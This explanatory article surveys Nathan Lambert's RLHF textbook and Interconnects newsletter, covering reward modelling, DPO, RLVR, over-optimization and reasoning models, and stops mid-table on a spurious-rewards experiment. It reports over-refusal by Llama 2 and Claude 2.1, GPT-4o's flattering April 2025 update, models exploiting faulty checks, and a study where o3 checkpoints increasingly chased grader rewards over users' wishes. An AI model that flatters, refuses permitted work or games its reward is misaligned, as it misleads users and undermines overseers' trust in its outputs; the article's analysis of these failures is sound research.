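# Nathan Lambert's RLHF book and the Interconnects newsletter, 2023 to 2025

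## Who is Nathan Lambert, and what are the RLHF book and Interconnects?

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who trains open language models and writes about how to train them. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is free online, and Manning published a print edition in July 2026. His newsletter, Interconnects, covers new AI models, the methods behind them and the organisations that build them.

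Both works grew out of a shortage of public knowledge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI said it had trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers that people are likely to prefer, using almost the same procedure as for an earlier model, InstructGPT. Few outsiders could act on that information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes open research groups that did not know of the closed companies' basic techniques or had trouble reproducing them, and that could not pay $100,000 to $1 million for the necessary data. Many companies doubted that they needed RLHF. Even in 2024, when the field was popular, Lambert could find nothing online about some standard methods, as he recalls in Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*. These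 included rejection sampling, in which developers generate many answers and train the model further on the best of them, and character training, which shapes a model's personality.

### From base model to assistant

A language model calculates how likely each token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token in text that typically totals 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the lecture slides in the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. This produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into a usable assistant or agent.

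Lambert shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under a law on internet gambling, a convention on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built by post-training that model, produces two sentences stating that Bush was president and that his two terms ran from January 2001 to January 2009.

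Both outputs contain the right name, so the base model already had the fact, and post-training changed what the model did with it. The example cannot show how much of that change came from RLHF, because Ai2 used several kinds of post-training on Tülu 3, and Lambert attributes the basic habit of answering questions to an earlier, simpler stage.

That stage is the first of three in the InstructGPT recipe, which OpenAI published in 2022 and which Lambert treats as the standard form of RLHF:

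1. Instruction tuning, on about 10,000 examples. The developers show the base model prompts with good answers, mostly written by people, and train it to imitate them. The training task is still next-token prediction; only the text is different.
2. Training a reward model, on 33,000 prompts. People compare alternative answers to the same prompt. The developers then train a copy of the instruction-tuned model on those comparisons until it can give any answer a single score.
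3. Reinforcement learning, on 31,000 prompts. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The prompt counts for the second and third steps come from OpenAI. Lambert gives a round figure of about 100,000 for each, and notes that OpenAI did not document whether it reused prompts across steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) compares InstructGPT with GPT-3, which has the same architecture but lacked the training on human data. Human raters found that InstructGPT's outputs were more appropriate and followed explicit constraints more reliably.

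Instruction tuning, the first step, trains the model token by token towards one particular answer. RLHF trains it on whole answers, using information about which of two answers is better and which kinds to avoid. Lambert argues that RLHF therefore generalises better to new subjects, though it takes more computing, data and time. It also introduces the risk of over-optimization. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a developer who pushes its score too far can make the real results worse. Developers usually guard against this with a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model moves away from the starting model.

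Two later methods recur throughout Lambert's work. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when its answer passes a check, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests, and uses no human preferences.

### Lambert's career and interests

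Lambert came to language models from robotics. He entered the University of California, Berkeley in 2017 to study microscopic electromechanical devices, but decided almost at once that he wanted to work on AI. He asked two leading professors of robot learning to take him on, and both declined. In his May 2025 Interconnects essay *My path into AI*, he describes entering the field indirectly, through a project that applied machine learning to tiny robots, followed by internships at Meta's AI research laboratory and DeepMind. He finished his doctorate in 2022 without a paper at any of the field's three main conferences.

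In May 2022 Lambert joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software for using them. By his own account, he did nothing very important there until ChatGPT appeared. He was then surprised to find no good introduction to RLHF, so he wrote one in about a week, though he had never implemented the method or read a paper on it in full. Hugging Face published the post, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* (2022), on 9 December. It spread widely, and the company had him form an RLHF team.

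He moved to Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, in October 2023. In his Interconnects post *Farewell Ai2*, he says he built RewardBench, the first test for comparing reward models, and helped release Tülu 2, an early large model trained with DPO. In 2024, by his account, he organised the larger Tülu 3 project, whose team coined the term RLVR. He also describes leading post-training for Olmo, Ai2's series of fully open models. A fully open model comes with its training data, code and weights (the trained parameters), while an open-weights model comes with only the weights, which anyone may download and run.

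In the book, Lambert reports that Chris Manning, a Stanford professor of language processing, thanked him for "saving DPO" after Tülu 2 and Zephyr-Beta, a Hugging Face model, had shown that the method worked. He repeats the story in the 2025 essay but adds that he had "little direct technical impact" on either model. He is open about the fact that he often contributed by organising, explaining and getting things released.

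Lambert left Ai2 in June 2026. He wrote that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind those of the leading labs as they had ever been, and that he wanted to fix this from somewhere new. He is now executive director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit for the open science of advanced AI.

Lambert has a professional stake in the open models he defends. While writing the essays of 2023 to 2025, he worked for two organisations committed to openness, and he remarked at the time that Ai2 got obvious value from his writing. In the farewell post, he attributes much of his rise to more senior scientists leaving for closed companies, which left room for the few who could still speak publicly.

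Lambert has also been a paid adviser since June 2026 to Arcee AI, which builds open-weights models, and to Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data and evaluations for AI developers, according to Interconnects' disclosures page. He also advised Tola Capital, an investment firm, in 2024. He accepts no advertising and says he invests only in index funds. In Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), he promised to give up the two newer roles if they stopped him from speaking his mind. Those two roles began too late to have influenced his writing from 2023 to 2025, but the Arcee role is relevant to his later posts on open models.

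### How the book came together

Lambert bought the book's web address in May 2024 and drafted the first chapters that August, beginning with rejection sampling. He made the drafts public while they were still very rough. One early build still has the template's sample table and a picture of "a cool seagull", and its chapter on over-optimization is only a heading. According to the changelog on the website of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he added chapters on reward models and regularization in October 2024 and on the main reinforcement learning algorithms in January 2025. It lists a first complete version in April 2025, which he posted that month to arXiv, the preprint server.

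Reasoning models, which developers train largely with RLVR to work through a problem at length before answering, drew much of the field's attention in 2025, while Lambert was still writing the book. He expanded his material on them in June and added a chapter on tool use in July. In January 2026 he reorganised the chapters to match the print edition, then continued adding and editing material until April. He still corrects the web version. Manning's edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has 312 pages and a foreword by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Lambert conceded at the launch that the title was "a little outdated", since RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training.

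The seventeen chapters fall into four groups:

| Group | Chapters | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 1–3 | Overview, short history, the training objective |
| Core training pipeline | 4–9 | Instruction tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning, reasoning, DPO and its relatives, rejection sampling |
| Data and preferences | 10–13 | What preferences are, how to collect them, synthetic data, tool use |
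| Practical considerations | 14–17 | Over-optimization, regularization, evaluation, model character and products |

The appendices cover definitions, the importance of style, and practical matters such as computing costs. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning itself takes up about a quarter of the text. Much of the rest covers data, measurement and the ways training goes wrong.

In the introduction, Lambert writes that the book is "*not* a comprehensive textbook" and that it should give readers the minimum they need to try a small implementation or start on the research papers. He left out most recent methods in favour of techniques and problems that had proved themselves repeatedly, and he considers it impossible to write an exact recipe for any particular need. The front matter of Manning's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* nevertheless calls it a "comprehensive overview".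 That is a fair description of its breadth, from philosophy to product design, but the book does not cover every variant of an algorithm. Lambert has in mind a reader with a bachelor's degree in computer science, which is a higher level than "introduction" may suggest.

Lambert releases the code in the source repository for *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The chapters have a Creative Commons licence that lets others share and adapt them for non-commercial purposes if they credit him and keep the same terms. Readers have contributed corrections and some of the content. The book also has a free twelve-hour video course and a free library on the *RLHF Book* site that compares a model's answers at different stages of post-training side by side.

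### The newsletter

Interconnects is older than the book and grew out of blogging that Lambert began in February 2019, before ChatGPT. He had written about 70 posts by the time of the Hugging Face introduction. The newsletter was called Democratizing Automation until he renamed it in 2023, and he began writing weekly around the same time. He explained the new name in Interconnects' *The next chapter*. An interconnect is the link that carries data between the processors in a computing cluster. It is often a bottleneck in training large models, but outsiders seldom notice it. He wanted to make similar links between research communities, particularly between language specialists and reinforcement learning specialists.

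In its review of the year, Interconnects (2025) counted 80 posts: 19 on prominent model releases, 11 roundups of new open models and datasets, 4 interviews, 6 recorded talks and 40 pieces of analysis. Lambert has written roundups, called the "Artifacts Log", with Florian Brand. Chinese open models came up in 26 of the year's posts, and the most-read piece, with 62,600 views, argued that the real cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 went well beyond the computing time for its final training run. Lambert also records most essays as audio. He writes like a practitioner thinking aloud, and calls the results raw and sometimes too technical.

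The only readership figures are the newsletter's own. Lambert put the audience at under 20,000 before 2025. In June 2026 he reported more than 70,000 subscribers, about 900 of them paying, so the total mostly measures free sign-ups. The Interconnects home page showed over 80,000 subscribers by late August. He describes the core readers as laboratory researchers, investors, policymakers and students, a group whose influence could be out of proportion to its size.

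Much of the newsletter ended up in the book. Lambert reworked older posts to tie the mathematical chapters together, which is why the book has more personal opinion than most textbooks. Two essays from early 2025 correspond to sections of the book. One is on character training, and the other is on what he calls elicitation, the idea that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. The first chapter also reuses a passage from the post *Tülu 3* on the slow start and sudden success of DPO, with little more than the tenses changed.

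This way of working preserved first-hand history that might otherwise have stayed in old posts, but it also left some outdated judgements in the book. The September 2026 build still describes UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, as arguably the best available for open recipes "a year after" Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. Those models came out in late 2023, so the assessment dates from the end of 2024.

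## How does the book explain learning from preferences, and why does it say the problem cannot be fully solved?

Developers use RLHF for requests that have no single correct answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, the book's tenth chapter, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. Readers can say which poem they prefer, but they can't mark either one right or wrong as they could an answer about who is president. A training algorithm needs a number, so developers must first turn people's choices into scores.

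### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the book's video course, calls the backbone of reward modelling. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

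Developers do not know the scores in advance. They find them by training the reward model on people's comparisons to minimise:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training pushes the scores towards the order people picked.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, question how well the Bradley-Terry model suits language models. Statisticians developed it for games among many players, but people compare only a few of a language model's possible answers, and they compare each of those with few others. A reward model has to predict the missing comparisons from similarities in the text.

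### Pursuing the score within limits

The reinforcement learning step combines this score with the KL penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the aim is to maximise:

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first model's probabilities have moved from the second's, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible result has an exact form:

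π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of one half, and the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

| β | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

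At β = 1, a model that always gave A would get a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. An unchanged model would get 0.5 with no penalty. A model that gave A 73% of the time would get 0.62, the highest total possible.

Now suppose that A beats B only because it flatters the user. Under Bradley-Terry, a one-point lead means that raters pick the flattering answer 73% of the time. At β = 1, the trained model flatters at the same rate. At β = 0.1, it flatters almost every time, far more often than raters would choose flattery. A β of 10 would prevent most of this, but it would hold back an honest answer with the same score just as much, because the penalty depends on how far the model has moved, whether or not the move was an improvement.

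DPO uses the same equation in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. That leaves a loss made up entirely of probabilities from the two language models:

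loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

In the example at β = 1, the first term inside the brackets is 0.38 and the second is −0.62, so the gap is 1, the same as the reward model's. DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it would learn flattery from the same comparisons. Lambert says in chapter 14, *Over Optimization*, that DPO and similar methods can still over-optimize, though developers may find the trade-off easier to manage.

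### Where the idea of a preference score came from

All of this mathematics assumes that people's preferences fit on one scale. In the chapter on preferences, which he added in December 2024, Lambert questions that assumption by tracing its history. Much of the chapter's text comes from *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick.

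The *Port-Royal Logic*, a French work of 1662, advised people to weigh the good and evil in an outcome together with its probability. In the early nineteenth century Jeremy Bentham argued that everything in life could be weighed. Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1931) was the first to put such ideas into quantitative form. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet four conditions:

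- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a change in the odds cannot offset it.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into both options does not change their order.

A rational person then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Lambert identifies this theorem as the justification for giving each answer one score.

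The algorithms have a separate origin, in engineering. In the 1950s Richard Bellman devised an equation for working out the best course of action step by step when the rules don't change. Reinforcement learning built on it and later succeeded at games and at controlling robots and fusion reactors. In those tasks the designer can write down a fixed reward.

Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF applied these tools to something of a different kind. The costs in an engineering problem are measurable quantities such as energy use. Human preferences drift, depend on the situation and differ from person to person, so RLHF borrows the algorithms without the guarantees that came with them. The paper separates the premises that theorists state openly from those that practitioners adopt without saying so. Five of the unstated ones bear directly on reward models:

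| What practitioners presume | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| Changing preferences do not spoil the reward | Tastes shift over time, and judging many examples in a row may itself shift them |
| Choices between pairs are an adequate basis for human values | The layout of the options influences the choice, and what people choose can differ from what they value |
| One model can represent many people | Averaging can flatten divided opinions, especially those of smaller groups |
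| The model's only preferences come from the collected data | The base model brings biases of its own |
| Training draws on all preferences evenly | A comparison about health care may count the same as one about food |

The paper contains no experiments and presents many of these points as questions for other researchers. Lambert has since become more definite. The chapter says RLHF "challenges" the conditions of the 1947 theorem, while his 2026 lecture says essentially none of them hold. Much of his evidence comes from psychology, economics and interface design rather than from studies of people rating chatbots. The paper reports that reward models and people agree on only about 60 to 75% of comparisons, but that figure does not separate careless rating from real differences of opinion.

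If the four conditions fail, one score may not represent a person's preferences exactly. It can still predict enough choices to be useful, as it did for InstructGPT. The history explains why a reward model will have errors, but not how large they will be.

### What voting theory adds

Even if each person had stable preferences, developers would have to combine them. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective one can meet a few basic fairness conditions at once. Some economists avoid the result by assuming that one person's gain can be compared with another's loss, but a choice between two chatbot answers doesn't show how they compare.

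Developers who pool many people's comparisons are using a voting rule, whether they intend to or not, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point about every method of learning from preferences. The voting rule equivalent to Bradley-Terry is the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it wins across all pairings. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 pairings, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on these comparisons would lean towards red, although a majority likes blue best.

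The paper calls this counterintuitive, but red is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. A bigger problem is that blue would beat red by three votes to two if green, which nobody ranks first, were left out, so the winner depends partly on which losing answers happen to be in the comparison.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model can have a worse fault, ranking B above A even when everyone prefers A. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. A model that could give any score to any answer would avoid this error, though it could still go against majorities. The paper also presents a different rule that passes both the unanimity and majority tests.

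According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that the standard method can satisfy both of Ge's requirements if some comparisons are given more weight in the Bradley-Terry loss. That particular failure is therefore not built into RLHF. A developer still has to decide which rule is fair, and collecting more data cannot settle that. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that collecting opinions from a wider range of people does not settle it either, because this changes who votes but does not fix the flaws in the voting rule.

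### When the score rises and the answers get worse

The fourteenth chapter covers over-optimization, which can happen when an algorithm pursues an imperfect score. Lambert distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model gets better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score no longer matches what users want. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Early symptoms in chatbots included stock phrases, hedging, excessive apologies and, in extreme cases, one word repeated over and over.

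The chapter's main evidence is an experiment that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and scored its answers with both. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first reward model no longer meant higher scores from the second.

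That result shows a language model exploiting quirks of one reward model. It cannot reveal mistakes that the two reward models share. For example, if the raters in both halves liked flattery, both scores would rise together. By Lambert's definitions, the experiment shows something closer to overfitting than to the deeper problem of a score that measures the wrong thing.

In *Lecture 9*, Lambert also describes a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that comes closer to testing the deeper problem. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against the proxies only. The proxy scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With larger proxies, the decline came later and was gentler. Because the gold model is only a stand-in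 for people, the curves are more reliable evidence of this pattern than of how far a commercial chatbot could safely be trained this way.

### Refusals and flattery

In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 chat model became notorious for refusing to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. It replied that it could not help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Claude 2.1 gave a similar refusal about Python processes. Critics called such refusals "too much RLHF".

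Lambert thinks that diagnosis is inaccurate. He blames developers' guidelines for collecting data, the balance they chose between caution and usefulness, and settings such as the system prompt, which gives a chatbot instructions before a conversation. Later events support him. Developers narrowed the range of requests they wanted models to refuse, researchers built tests for excessive refusal, and the problem became much less prominent even though developers still used RLHF.

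The flattery episode of April 2025 fits the theory better. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version agreed with almost anything. When a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small set of users. Expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

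Lambert reads the episode as partly ordinary over-optimization and partly a risk that OpenAI took by training on user reactions without enough controls. He rejects the idea that the company made the model flattering on purpose to hold users' attention, a suspicion he says was common among well-respected people in the field. His evidence is that OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy, and that people doing this work at several laboratories told him they were not thinking about user retention. Anyone can check the published rules, but not the private conversations. Neither excludes indirect commercial pressure, because a company that rewards thumbs-up clicks can get an ingratiating model without intending to.

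He also wrote that reinforcement learning, given several rewards, will always pursue the simplest. By 2026 he was calling this "my intuition", a better description. OpenAI's account supports the narrower claim that the new signal was enough to change the outcome.

### How much can better data and regularization fix?

Lambert concludes that over-optimization is a problem "that RLHF can never fully solve". His reason is that the reward comes from a learned model, whereas designers of traditional reinforcement learning tasks try to write a reward that captures the whole task. Some of the resulting error is reducible:

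- More comparisons and larger reward models reduce errors that come from limited data.
- Combining several reward models makes it harder for a language model to exploit the quirks of one.
- A stronger KL penalty, or an earlier end to training, keeps the model closer to the kinds of answers on which the score is reliable.

None of these helps when the raters prefer the worse answer. In the two-answer example, a million more comparisons would only measure the flattering answer's one-point lead more precisely. Developers would need a different kind of information, such as ratings from people who check the facts or a direct test for flattery before release. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If he is right, changing who rates the answers would help more than adding ratings of the same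 kind.

Lambert's claim that the problem can "never" be fully solved is convincing if a full solution means a score that developers could maximise without limit on any open-ended request. No finite set of comparisons can rule out errors among all possible answers, and some disagreements between people have no correct resolution. But the damage need not be large, because a developer can stop while quality is still improving. Any reward that measures the goal imperfectly has the same weakness, even if it isn't learned from people. Lambert notes that models trained on automatic checks now exploit those checks.

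### The wider case against relying on RLHF

The book covers misalignment only in a short section at the end of chapter 14, and most of that section concerns sycophancy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) covers a much broader range of problems. Its 32 authors, who include Lambert's co-author Gilbert, divide these into problems that better RLHF could address and fundamental ones that would need a different method.

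One fundamental problem they identify is that people cannot reliably judge difficult work. In a study they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Another is that a model can win approval by misleading people, for example by sounding confident when it is wrong. Even a reward model that predicted human ratings perfectly would reward mistakes that raters overlook. The raters' fallibility is a stronger reason for pessimism than the one in Lambert's chapter, because the problem gets worse as models take on work beyond the raters' abilities.

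Casper and colleagues also cover dangers that the book's section on misalignment leaves out, including raters who deliberately plant harmful behaviour and users who trick a model into ignoring its limits. They are more cautious than Lambert about sycophancy, noting that models show it before any RLHF and that it is unclear how much RLHF causes it. Later work still draws on their main list of problems. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, for example, cites a 2023 survey for the difficulty of representing diverse values with a single reward.

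Lambert knew of these arguments, since his 2023 paper cites Casper and colleagues' paper and sets out to go beyond it. The book's narrower treatment suits a manual for people who train models, but a reader relying on it alone would learn much more about controlling a reward score than about what to do when human judgement fails. Casper and colleagues recommend backing up RLHF with other safety measures and having companies disclose how they use it. Lambert also wants disclosure, because companies keep their preference data private and outsiders therefore cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received.

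## What did Lambert think reinforcement learning adds to a model, and how far would it go?

Lambert formed his views on reinforcement learning while helping to train open models, and the first influential ones used DPO instead. Researchers published DPO in May 2023, but no influential model used it until Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 that autumn. Lambert recalls in the book that these models succeeded because their developers found a lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the model's parameters less.

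A year later, the Tülu 3 team compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same kind of preference data. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, and PPO's average scores were slightly lower, though the team had not tuned it carefully. Because PPO needed so much more compute, they used DPO for preferences and kept reinforcement learning for tasks in which a program could check the answer.

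### Tülu 3 and the verifiable reward

Lambert's book gives the three training stages of Tülu 3 in round numbers: instruction tuning on about 1 million examples, preference training on about 1 million pairs, and RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The *Tülu 3* paper of November 2024 lists 939,344 prompts for the first stage, 354,192 preference pairs for the second and 29,946 prompts for the third. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, was trained with RLVR on only 7,500 competition problems, which is closer to the book's figure.

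The reward in the last stage is simple to compute. For a school arithmetic problem, a program compares the last number in the model's answer with the known solution. For an instruction such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs", a program checks whether the answer complies. The objective is the same as in RLHF, including the KL penalty, except that this check replaces the reward model. An answer earns 10 if it passes and 0 if it fails, even if the working is good. The team also deducted 10 points when a model reached the length limit before finishing.

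The following table compares scores before and after the RLVR stage. MATH has competition problems, GSM8K has school word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Model size | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 42.0 → 43.7 | 84.3 → 87.6 | 81.1 → 82.4 | 64.4 → 64.8 |
| 70 billion | 62.3 → 63.0 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 76.0 |
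| 405 billion | 59.9 → 67.3 | 94.2 → 95.5 | 85.0 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

These are modest gains. In the smallest model, preference training had raised the average by about four points, ten times as much as RLVR did. The 405-billion-parameter model's gain on MATH is the largest in the table, but preference training had just lowered that score from 63.4 to 59.9, so almost half the gain only made up for that drop. The team stopped that run after 75 steps because it lacked computing power, while the score was still rising.

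Lambert values reinforcement learning partly because it can improve one skill without damaging others. Results from the largest Tülu 3 model support this, since its reinforcement learning stage used only mathematics and none of its ten benchmark scores fell by more than 1.3 points. He also writes that the updates "generally help the model a lot", but admits that this is hard to quantify and that nobody fully knows why they help.

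### o1, R1 and o3 as they appeared

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this kind of training much more important. While the model was still a rumour, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's Strawberry, LM self-talk, inference scaling laws, and spending more on inference* that using more computing power on each answer could improve results from a model of any size, and that developers were neglecting this.

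OpenAI disclosed little about how it built o1. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Lambert inferred that the company had trained it on long chains of reasoning with a great deal of reinforcement learning. He also thought that o1 ran an "online search" while answering. The first inference held up well, but the second did not. By December 2024 he was describing o1's output as one long chain of thought, produced in the ordinary way.

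The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a description of its training. Lambert's post the next day, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, called it a true replication of o1. R1's recipe has four stages, and none of them trains the model to run a separate search:

1. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning. DeepSeek generated examples with R1-Zero, an earlier model, filtered them heavily and trained its base model on them. Lambert puts the number at more than 100,000.
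2. Large-scale RLVR. The model attempted reasoning problems repeatedly until its benchmark scores levelled off.
3. Rejection sampling. DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest general requests.
4. Mixed reinforcement learning. Automatic checks scored the reasoning problems, and reward models scored the general requests.

RLHF therefore remains in the final stage, alongside RLVR. For several 2026 models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3, developers changed this sequence. They first trained separate specialists with reinforcement learning, then trained one final model to learn from all of them.

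A week after R1's release, Lambert published a post arguing that reasoning models would generalise and that people underestimated their long-term potential. According to the book's later history, reasoning models found their main commercial use as coding agents, which supports his argument in at least one respect.

Lambert saw OpenAI's o3 as a bigger change than o1. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, just after he gave a conference talk on reasoning. When he released the recording, *The State of Reasoning*, he told listeners to expect even more progress in 2025 than the talk suggested. By May 2025 he was writing that o3 handled ordinary search queries in ways no language model had before. He guessed that post-training had used 1 to 3% of the total computing for o1 and 10 to 30% for o3, probably near the lower end. He said he had no firm evidence for these percentages, though OpenAI had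 shown a tenfold increase between the two models.

### How models exploit automatic checks

A verifiable reward avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but somebody still has to design the check that assigns it. In *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects, May 2025), Lambert describes two ways this can go wrong. If the check is too hard to pass, nearly every answer scores zero and the model learns almost nothing. If the check has bugs, training pushes the model towards answers that score well because of them, such as longer ones.

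Tülu 3 had already shown signs that RLVR had limits. When the team weakened the KL penalty, the models' average scores usually fell. The team also wrote a new set of checkable instructions, similar to IFEval's but with different constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on the new set. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size dropped almost as much, from 80.6 to 26.1, so RLVR was not the only cause. The new constraints may also have been harder. Even so, a high score on one checkable test was poor evidence that a model could follow checkable instructions in general.

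According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), whether a model exploits a faulty check depends on the kind of error, whether the model ever produces an answer that triggers it, and how easily the model can earn reward honestly. Greater ability can therefore make the problem worse, because a stronger model is more likely to stumble on the flaw. In one experiment the review covers, Llama 3.1 8B resisted cheating even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

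Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a broader effect in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward. Lambert's account of buggy checks explains how a model learns a particular bad habit. This experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to work out what the grader will reward, a tendency that fixing individual bugs would not remove.

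### The elicitation view

Lambert thinks post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has, and he compares it to Formula 1. Teams start a season with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems. He says the best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next.

His main example is OLMoE, a small open model from Ai2. A second version of its post-training raised its average evaluation score from 35 to 48 without changing most of the pretraining. The gain shows how much room for improvement a first attempt can leave. The ability may already have been in the base model, or the model may have learned something new in post-training. It is even harder to tell which because Lambert counts the last part of pretraining, on high-quality text, as post-training here.

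The elicitation view resembles the "superficial alignment" hypothesis from a 2023 paper, *LIMA*. *LIMA* argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people, so a small set of examples should be enough. Lambert thinks some of the intuitions in *LIMA* are right, but for the wrong reasons. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat tests. But those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, and he notes that Meta would not have trained its Llama chat models on so little data.

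His best counterexample is mathematical reasoning. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a base model on some mathematics problems, the model learns to write out long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of other reasoning tests. That change is too large to call "superficial". The example is still compatible with elicitation, since the base model may already have been able to reason this way but seldom did so.

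### Rewards from a coin toss

In 2025 Lambert helped with an experiment that seemed to strongly support the elicitation view. For *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards of decreasing quality and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
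| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
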